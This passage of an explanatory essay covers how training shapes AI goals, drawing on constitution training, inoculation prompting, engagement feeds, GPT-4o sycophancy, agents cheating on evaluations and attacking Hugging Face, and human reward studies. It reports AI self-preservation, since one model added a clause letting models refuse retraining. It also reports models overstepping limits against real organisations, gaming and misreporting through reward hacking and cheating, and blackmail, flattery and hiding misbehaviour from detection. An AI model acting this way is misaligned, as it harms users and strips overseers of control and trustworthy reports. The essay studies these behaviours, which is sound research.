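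In other experiments, the researchers trained a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) on invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it a modest amount of ordinary chat training. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator who described the AI's reasons and state of mind. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

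A model could learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to do best on the blackmail test, which suggests that they did more than recite it, although larger amounts of training text might have improved memory and behaviour separately. However, the models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Opus 4.5 still did.

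The improvements also lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller model, but the tasks in that experiment rewarded the harmless behaviour that the documents described. The experiment did not include a grader that gives a higher score to wax apricots, and Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking from tasks that encourage it. Mallen's selection model predicts the same, because describing a goal gives it an early advantage but only delays a competing goal that earns more reward.

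Seven months later, Jack Lindsey (2026), writing on behalf of another team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less hopeful. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Sonnet 4.5 is an example. He also cited recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had been using Kutasov and colleagues' methods on its released models since Opus 4.5. The methods were therefore not enough to prevent such behaviour, though nobody knows how often it would have happened without them.

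Developers are still pursuing the approach. OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which introduces a new version of the company's public guidelines for model behaviour.

### Saying that the exploit is allowed

Instructions in a training prompt can also change what a model learns from bad examples. Inoculation prompting uses this effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on answers to programming problems. Every answer was a hack that passed the one visible test by hard-coding the expected result. In some runs, the prompt included an instruction to write code that works only for that test.

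The researchers then gave the models new problems without this instruction. The models that had trained with it hacked less and wrote more correct solutions than those that had trained on the same answers without it. With two of the four instructions tested, the model did better than before training, even though all its training answers were hacks. It had probably learned to follow instructions and write valid Python without learning to hack by default.

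In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." After training, the model answered other questions in English when the instruction was absent, but often still in capitals.

To see how this could work, suppose the model initially gives a Spanish answer with probability 1%, and the instruction raises this to 95%. Without the instruction, each example pushes the model towards Spanish by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. With it, the push is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, about 20 times smaller. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the model still learns to use them. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that there is less pressure to change the model as a whole when the prompt already makes the behaviour unsurprising.

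They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated this wider misbehaviour for three datasets, one of which contained only unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it, because the added sentence described the wider misbehaviour, not the fault in the code.

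The meaning of the instruction matters, since a similar-looking prompt that mentioned writing code but not the subtle errors did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked only after this training. This is fairly direct evidence that a name can steer what a model learns only if the model already connects the name to the right concept.

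Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually did more to prevent the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. But in the Qwen 2 experiment, the instructions worked even though none of them made the untrained model hack, so the simple explanation in terms of surprise is incomplete.

The method can also be fragile. In a test of whether models agree with users' wrong answers, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to. Early results also suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Wichers and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on examples, though Anthropic had similar success with reinforcement learning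 in its work on reward hacking.

Later evidence shows that the misbehaviour may still be there. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers under several harmless system prompts. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that telling such a model "You write insecure code" could bring the wider misbehaviour back, even though this sentence was not in the training prompts and contained no malicious instruction.

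In these experiments, the model learned different things from identical answers, depending on the words that accompanied them. The developer hoped the model would learn to misbehave only on request, but the examples didn't determine what would count as a request. A developer who tests only with the usual prompt could miss other prompts that still trigger the misbehaviour.

### What the words leave open

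English speakers use "apricot" for the fruit, whether or not anyone checks it, so a model that learns from their writing plausibly has a concept of the fruit itself. Later training may connect the model's behaviour to that concept or to a different one. Claude reviewed and rewrote every answer in the advice set to fit the constitution. It would have accepted answers that showed real care and answers that only seemed to, so a model could learn from this set either to care or to produce what a grader takes for care.

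The reasons in these examples were explanations the assistant gave the user, and the researchers had turned off the separate reasoning Claude can do before it answers. A model might therefore learn to write good explanations without learning to make its choices for those reasons. The fall in blackmail shows that the training changed what the models did as well as what they wrote, but it does not establish that they acted for the reasons they gave.

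The blackmail result is weaker evidence about unobserved states, because anyone who reads the transcript can see the blackmail. A model whose only goal was to make its transcript look good to a grader would also avoid blackmail. A better test would put the model in a simulated kitchen where it can tell real apricots from wax ones, but only the simulator's records show which it served.

Training on documents can also teach a model to seek its grader's approval, as it did when Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. The ability to learn a goal from text therefore doesn't favour goals about the world over goals about the grader.

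Text has one large advantage over reward. The author of a story decides what is true in it, so the story can include cases that separate the intended goal from its proxies, even if no grader could detect the difference. For example, an AI might serve the real apricot instead of the wax one and lose a point for it, while every other character believes that both are real. Nobody needs a sensor for wax to write this story or to train a model on it. However, the model might learn only how AIs behave in stories.

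Developers can check the result only through what they observe, and some of that evidence is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who read such a model's written reasoning may therefore learn less about why it acted.

The training text also needs checking, because other models now write much of it. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to generate documents that would teach a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception that Lundqvist had not requested, allowing a model to refuse to carry out changes it finds abhorrent. However many of the documents the model was trained on, it never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same technique had worked for other beliefs. Lundqvist calls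 this highly anecdotal. The exception was found only because the experiment happened to test for consent to retraining. An unwanted clause about something that no test covers would be much harder to find.

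## Deployed systems trained on clicks, ratings and scores

Users of a deployed AI system test it on a larger scale than any laboratory can, and they may find faults that no test covered. But nobody arranges their situations to separate the intended goal from its proxies, as researchers did when they moved the coin, so the results are harder to interpret.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Suppose a social media company wants people to find its feed worth their time. It can't observe this directly, so it ranks posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. Engagement may also be part of what companies want, since they make money from attention, but it isn't the same as what users want.

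Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the difference with 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

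| Measure | Algorithm's choice compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. But users' satisfaction with their tweets hardly changed, and for political tweets it fell. Users' choices of whom to follow don't explain these results, because the tweets selected with and without the algorithm both reflected those choices at the time.

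The researchers then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and it was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A developer who wants a well-informed public could therefore find that what people say they want is an incomplete measure too. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem, but the test was limited because there were only about 20 tweets to choose from, and about half of them had been selected for engagement.

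Later studies support the same conclusion. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users set weights on the values they wanted their feed to reflect. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the conflict between engagement ranking and users' values on X (formerly Twitter). In Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*, Epstein says platforms use engagement because it is easy to measure.

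Companies may be able to improve their feeds without giving up much. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month field experiment in which one feed was ranked by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform.

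A feed can also change things that its signal doesn't measure. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 Americans to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Moving people onto the algorithmic feed raised their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative, but moving people off it had no comparable effect. However, Milli and colleagues discuss a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

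An algorithm could produce all of these results without having a goal about people's opinions. The engagement rankings follow a rule that the company chose, so these studies show how far a measurement can differ from what users want. They provide much less evidence about which goal a system acquires when the goal has to come from training.

### A flattering chatbot

Much more of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

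OpenAI wanted replies that would serve people well over time. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account quoted by Futurism, it wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal.

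Adding a useful signal can lead training to reward flattery over candour. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users approve of 60% of candid replies and 80% of flattering ones. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply scores 0.7 − 0.1w overall and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.2w. The flattering reply scores higher overall once w exceeds one third, even though the primary signal still scores the candid one higher.

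Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but they had not been told to look for flattery. Users had also responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different people. Those tests could not show that immediate reactions were a poor guide, because they relied on the same reactions. The shopping assistant that made false promises also had good ratings until its customers learned what they had bought.

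The episode is good evidence that ratings can train a model to flatter, but it doesn't show what the model's goal was. GPT-4o might have aimed at approval, acquired a habit of praising people, or come to treat agreement as a form of help. Training would have strengthened any of these if flattery earned more reward. Calling the result deceptive inflation would not show which of them the model learned.

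### Agents that cheat on hard tasks

Agents can do more to affect their own scores than chatbots can. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, these companies' agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. In some runs on long tasks that appeared successful, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

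Cheating can be common enough to make a score meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The wanted state was a task completed within the rules, and the measurement was an automatic score. The estimate depended almost entirely on what the evaluators did about the difference:

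| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do. It also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate describes a model's behavior only in a particular test.

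The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without breaking the rules of the exercise. All five attempted to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are lower bounds because the program that searched the transcripts for cheating misses some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a good deal.

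Asking the models about the cheating afterwards did not settle what they had been trying to do. They did not reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating either.

### What an impossible task can reveal

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored.

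The investigators based this on the agents' written reasoning. Of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them, while another 30 or so seemed to be mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. AI models did the sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it closely.

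An impossible task is a distinguishing case. If the agent can do the task honestly, the honest solution also earns the score. If it can't, an agent that wants to do what it was asked has nothing left to do except report the problem, while an agent that wants the score still has a reason to continue. Several other motives lead to the same cheating, though, as a simplified comparison shows:

| What the agent wants | Impossible task, agent expects a score | Impossible task, agent expects no score |
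|---|---|---|
| To do the task as instructed | Reports the problem | Reports the problem |
| A high score for its own sake | Cheats | Has no reason to cheat |
| A high score so that developers will deploy it | Cheats | Has no reason to cheat |
| To produce something that looks like a finished task | Cheats | Cheats |

The July incident belongs in the middle column. It is evidence against the top row for the agents that took part, but it can't distinguish between the other three rows. To do that, researchers would have to vary whether the agent expects a score, and then what it thinks a good score will bring it later. Researchers have begun to vary such beliefs in laboratory tests of reward-seeking, but an incident happens only once, so they can't vary the agents' beliefs in it.

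The agents' motive may also have been less selfish than their interest in the scorer suggests. Some risked failing their own task to gather information that could only help others, which an agent that wanted only its own score would not do. This behaviour fits Anders and Alex's suggestion that a model may seek reward for all its copies. It also fits a habit of cooperation, since one researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

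The incident also doesn't meet Turner's conditions for being wrong about reward, because an agent with an impossible task can't choose between getting more reward and completing the task. Scores from outside evaluations don't normally update the model, so an agent that cheats in one may have learned during training to pursue high scores and kept that goal in the evaluation, where high scores earn it no reward.

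### The runs that nobody hears about

People investigate incidents because something went wrong, so a collection of incidents can't show how often agents behave well. A count of all runs gives a better idea. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs.

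Mistakes in the set-up led some of those agents to believe wrongly that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. But AISI doesn't think this fully explains why agents overstepped those limits, since in some runs an agent did so even though it had the instructions it needed. Pressure makes such behaviour easier to see and may make it more likely, but an agent can apparently overstep without it.

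Counts of detected cases can also be too low, and a falling count doesn't necessarily mean that models are misbehaving less. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. If later models showed much less visible misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders would need extensive access to a company's internal systems to tell whether its models had really improved or had only learned to hide their misbehaviour.

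AISI also found cases in which a model considered cheating in its reasoning and then decided against it. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent concluded that the others' activity was malicious and, METR reports, chose not to take part. Such restraint is evidence against the idea that these models will do anything for a score. It does not prove that they have a goal about the world, because a model could also have learned that graders penalise malicious behaviour. The agent's recorded reason was that the activity was malicious, and it did not mention being caught, which makes a simple fear of detection less likely in its case.

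## Humans: sensory reward and goals about the real world

People also learn partly from reward, and their brains receive only signals from the eyes, tongue, gut and other organs. Yet most people would say they want real friends, not merely the feeling of having them. If they are right about themselves, a learning process that runs on sensory signals has already produced goals about the world. But people can be wrong about what they want, so it helps to look at what they choose when they can have either the feeling or the real thing, but not both.

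### Would people plug in?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give a person any experience they liked. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that philosophers have used the example mainly against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The example also helps distinguish wanting an experience from wanting something in the real world. Someone who wants only the feeling of friendship should plug in, but someone who wants friends should refuse, because the friend they would seem to make would not exist.

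Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put the choice to 79 people, 84% chose reality, as did 71% in a later study with a shorter description. But many of the refusals are hard to interpret. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study ignored part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% said, roughly, that it would be depressing to come out every two years, as Nozick's first version requires.

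People may also refuse to plug into an experience machine simply because they prefer things to stay as they are. Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that this status quo bias is the best explanation. Felipe De Brigard tested it in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine, then asked whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that about half did when he told them nothing about their real life, and that few did when they would be in a maximum security prison. Only half wanted to unplug even when they would be multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

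Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the reversed question has the opposite bias because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers avoided this by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and must now pick one for good. Boris has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Rowland then asked a new group almost the same question, but stated that Boris would be equally happy either way.

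| Choice | People asked | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original question | 79 | 84% |
| Reversed, real life not described | 24 | 54% |
| Reversed, real life in prison | 24 | 13% |
| Reversed, real life as a millionaire in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| For Boris, machine more enjoyable | 82 | 45.5% |
| For Boris, both equally enjoyable | 81 | 90% |

De Brigard's groups were small, so a result of 54% among 24 students is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to about three quarters. In Weijers's experiments, neutralising the status quo accounted for only 12 points of the roughly 40-point difference between Nozick's question and the one about Boris. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounted for another 12, and removing distractions from the story accounted for 16. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard still sees his reversed scenario as evidence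 that such biases play a role.

Rowland's result is the most useful one here because people who cared only about experience would be indifferent between two equally happy lives, so about half should pick each. 73 of 81 people picked the real life over the machine. Of the eight who picked the machine, seven either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Rowland didn't offer the option "it makes no difference", but only one of the 73 said they would have chosen it. Together, the two questions about Boris suggest that most people value both reality and pleasure, and that enough extra pleasure can outweigh reality.

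All of these choices are hypothetical, and the questions about Boris concern what is best for him, not what people would do. Some philosophers also suspect that pleasure explains the refusals, because the thought of life in a tank is unpleasant now. Even if they are right, a present feeling can decide a choice without being its goal. Someone who shudders at the idea of imaginary friends is responding to the fact that the friends would be imaginary. They judge the future by what they care about now, just as Everitt and colleagues' agent judges it by its current reward function.

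People's actual choices also suggest that they care about outcomes they will never observe. They buy life insurance even though it pays out only after they die, so they will never learn what their family did with the money. They may enjoy the peace of mind, but they don't look for convincing forged policies, which could provide it for less money.

### When the reward is within reach

Researchers have given animals, and a few people, direct control over their own reward. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current with a lever. When the electrodes were in certain places, the rats pressed the lever again and again. In later experiments, some hungry rats that had only a short time each day to feed spent it pressing the lever and starved. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent similarly uses its delusion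 box to control its own reward signal.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a human case in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she found that the current also gave her erotic sensations. She came to stimulate herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family. But at times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. If the reward had been her only goal, she would have had no reason to ask them to limit her access.

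Addiction has a similar pattern. Many people who are addicted to a drug want to stop, and many others refuse to try heroin although they have heard how good it feels. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. People feel little desire for heroin until it has rewarded them, and a strong desire afterwards. The evidence isn't decisive, because heroin also ruins most other pleasures in the long run, so someone who planned carefully to get the most pleasure might refuse it too.

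Contraception shows a different gap, between people's goals and what natural selection favoured. Genes that made sex rewarding spread because sex led to children. Once people had reliable contraception, many kept having sex and had fewer children. Couples who use contraception want sex, closeness to a partner, or more time and money for the children they already have. They rarely think about reward signals, though their behaviour can be described as seizing reward. Selection over millions of years produced people who pursue things that used to go together with having descendants, and few who pursue descendants above all else, which is discouraging for AI developers.

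### Outcomes and habits

A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may press out of habit. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested which by training hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and giving them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free ones. In the final test, the lever delivered nothing, so the rats couldn't learn anything new from pressing it. The rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others.

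Suppose each pellet was worth 10 to the rat before the illness and is worth −5 afterwards. A rat that acts from habit has stored a value of 10 for pressing the lever, as in Q-learning, and the illness doesn't change that value because it didn't follow a press. A rat that looks ahead works out that pressing leads to a pellet now worth −5, so it stops. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the illness, while rats that had made 500 pressed just as much as before.

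So even a rat can act on a representation of an outcome, but the value of that outcome still seems to come from direct experience. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that after a single bout of illness, rats kept pressing the lever until they had tasted the food again. The rats knew what the lever did, but they had to taste the food to learn that they no longer liked it.

These experiments show that rats can act for an outcome rather than from habit, but they don't show whether that outcome is the food or its taste. Rats will also work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. But they come to prefer a flavour if researchers pump sugar solution into their stomachs whenever they taste it, so their training signal includes the gut as well as the tongue. A wax apricot that looked and tasted real would still not produce the signal from the gut. Much of what looks like a goal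 about real food may therefore come from having several sensors. Having several sensors cannot explain why people care about things that none of their sensors detect.

### What genes can and cannot specify

Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that AI safety researchers had neglected this question. People are the only generally intelligent systems anyone has been able to study for long, and many of them care about friends, strangers or animals. Some learning process inside each person must produce this concern. Turner and Pope thought it wasn't enough to say that evolution made people kind, because that doesn't explain how a particular brain comes to care about a particular friend. Similarly, engineers who wanted to fly had to learn what keeps a bird in the air, but could ignore the evolutionary pressures that produced birds.

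Turner thinks genes mostly can't build in goals about the real world, because of a version of the pointers problem. A designer can't point in advance to a concept that an AI has yet to learn, and genes likewise can't point to a concept like death before a person learns it. If the cortex starts out more or less random and learns its concepts from experience, no gene can wire up a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and makes them afraid. The same would be true of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or the difference between reality and fiction.

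Genes can specify a simple detector for a cute face and connect it to reward, because the nerve fibres from the eye always arrive in roughly the same place. Turner also considered whether concepts might form in predictable places relative to one another, with "person" always near the areas that recognise shapes. But people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas and still care about others, so a detector at a fixed spot can't explain why people care about others.

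He concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. It is possible to connect a goal to a learned concept in advance, and the genome does so.
2. The genome does so in some way that AI developers can't copy.
3. The genome can't address most learned concepts, and people's values come from somewhere else.

The first possibility would mean a solution to the pointers problem exists and can be found by studying brains. The third, which Turner favoured, would mean crude rewards plus learning are enough to produce goals about people and things. He has become less sure of it. In 2022 he estimated a 3% to 8% probability that the genome addresses several interesting kinds of thought. In 2024 he raised his estimate to 30%, after researchers found they could confine what a neural network learns from certain data to a chosen region of the network. This suggests genes might do something similar.

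### How values could attach to learned concepts

Turner and Pope's shard theory describes how the third possibility could work. In this account, the brain learns to predict what it will see, hear and feel, and so builds a world model with concepts such as "friend" and "apricot". Innate circuits produce reward for simple things like sweetness or a smile, and the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who tells a joke that makes a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts behind telling the joke and deciding to meet the friend. Over time this produces a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it formed.

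A rule from research on animal learning shows why such a value might favour the real thing. Let each concept i that is active when the reward r arrives have a value vᵢ, and update it by

vᵢ ← vᵢ + α · (r − Σⱼ vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the active concepts and α is the learning rate. Suppose a child eats an apricot, the reward is 1, α is 0.5, and two concepts are active: "is an apricot" and "looks like an apricot". Both start at 0 and rise to 0.5. Together they now predict the reward exactly, so further apricots change nothing. If the child later has to choose between an apricot and something they know to be wax, the apricot activates both concepts and is worth 1, while the wax is worth 0.5. The child prefers the apricot although no reward ever depended on the difference.

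This works only because the child's world model already has separate concepts for the fruit and its appearance, and only when the child can tell which is which. Concepts such as "tastes nice" are active at the same time and also gain value. The resulting mixture fits the finding that people care about both reality and pleasure.

The order in which a person learns concepts also matters. When the same person learns at twenty that their brain contains a reward signal, their concept of apricots already accounts for the reward, so the term in brackets is zero and the new concept gains nothing. People may be partly protected from wanting reward itself because they learn about it so late. A language model does not have this protection if it has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

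Values then affect what a person learns next. Someone who comes to care about a friend spends more time with them, which can deepen that care, and may avoid a drug because it would make them care less. People also acquire many values through language and example, including some that their own rewards would be unlikely to have taught them, such as concern for people not yet born.

### Keeping reward out of perception

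This account requires the world model to stay accurate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute who works on the brain, argued in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* that if reward could alter what a person perceives, the easiest way to satisfy a desire for apricots would be to see apricots everywhere. He later replaced his first example with a report card full of top grades. Opening the card is rewarding, but the innate parts of the brain can't read, so the reward depends on how the learned parts interpret the card. If reward also trained those parts, they would learn to see top grades on every card.

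Prediction doesn't have this problem, since a hopeful misreading leads to wrong predictions about what comes next. It also provides more information than reward does. Byrnes compares reward to a teacher who says only that an essay was bad, and a prediction error to one who says which paragraphs were too long. The brain's anatomy partly fits this account, since the basal ganglia, a set of structures central to learning from reward, send signals to the frontal lobe, where plans form, but mostly not to the areas that process the senses.

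Some experiments seem to contradict Byrnes, because reward does change activity in the visual cortex. In one, monkeys looked at dots whose colour determined how much reward they would get, and cells in the first visual area responded according to that amount. Byrnes thinks the monkeys simply paid closer attention to the more valuable dots, and the cells most affected by value were also the most affected by attention. In another, rats' visual cortex learned to predict when a drop of water would come after a number of licks. He suggests that the cortex was learning to predict a shift in the rat's attention.

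A reader objected that experts learn to see differently, so reward must shape perception somehow. Byrnes agreed that it does so indirectly, because people learn from reward where to look, and their visual areas then learn to predict what they find there. Another reader pointed out that every layer of DeepMind's Atari-playing agents was trained on the game's score, including the layers that process the picture, and that the agents worked well. Byrnes replied that the score came from the game, so the agent couldn't raise it by misreading the screen. An agent that did misread the screen would fall into a snake pit and start again with better weights, but an animal can't start again after a fatal mistake.

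Byrnes has since warned that he no longer endorses everything in the essay, and he now limits the claim to early stages of perception. People's wishes do influence what they believe about less visible matters, such as their own talents. Still, an AI with goals about the world would need a world model that its reward doesn't distort. The brain may partly achieve this by training its model on something other than reward.

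### Heritable values and older controls

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks shard theory leaves far too little to the genes. He cites twin studies that put the heritability of political values at about 40%. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49%, and growing up in the same family typically made little difference. Miller would expect heritability to fall with age if genes only set up a few drives before birth, but it often rises, as it does for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven. He also finds Turner's argument about the genome confused. Genes can build a heart without locating a finished one, and he sees no reason why values should be different.

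The heritability found in twin studies doesn't show how genes affect values. Whether people vote is heritable, but nobody thinks a gene detects ballot papers. Genes could affect values by changing how rewarding people find approval or novelty, how fast they learn, or how their brain regions connect. These differences could have larger effects as people get older and choose their own friends and surroundings. The comparison with the heart doesn't address Turner's argument either, because a heart develops in a predictable place from cells that genes control at every step, whereas a concept such as "parliament" depends on what a person happens to learn.

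Miller's evidence counts against any version of the theory in which everyone starts with the same few drives and experience supplies the rest, but it leaves open whether genes can pick out learned concepts. There is also evidence of how much experience can affect perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look shorter. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when that line was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not experience the illusion.

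A more direct challenge to Turner is that a learned concept can be connected to an innate reaction without any gene encoding where that concept is in the brain. Long before the cortex evolved, animals used hormones, reflexes and other bodily controls to seek food and mates and avoid danger. When the cortex evolved, part of what it learned to predict was the state of the body, including hunger, fear and arousal. Thinking of a stranger with a weapon makes the heart race because the brain has learned that such situations go with fear. On this view, the genome has far more access to learned concepts than Turner allowed.

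Turner accepted that he should have discussed these older controls, but he questioned whether anyone has shown that they affect the concepts that matter. He also didn't see how they would make it easier to build in love for one's family. Fear has an obvious corresponding bodily state, but it is less clear what state corresponds to a friend's happiness when the friend is in another country.

Byrnes has tried to work this out. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses the division and expects that understanding how the second teaches the first will help with AI alignment. In the case of spiders, the steps are roughly these:

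1. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to something small that scuttles. It is crude, so it also responds to centipedes and misses a spider that sits still.
2. The reaction draws the person's attention to the spider and interrupts any daydream.
3. Another part of the brain learns to predict the reaction from whatever the cortex is thinking at that moment.
4. Later, the thought of a spider is enough to cause the reaction, for instance when somebody says that there is one behind you.

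The innate detector is a grader whose labels train a second, learned grader. The learned grader can respond to facts that the innate detector cannot detect, but it may also learn the detector's mistakes, as with centipedes.

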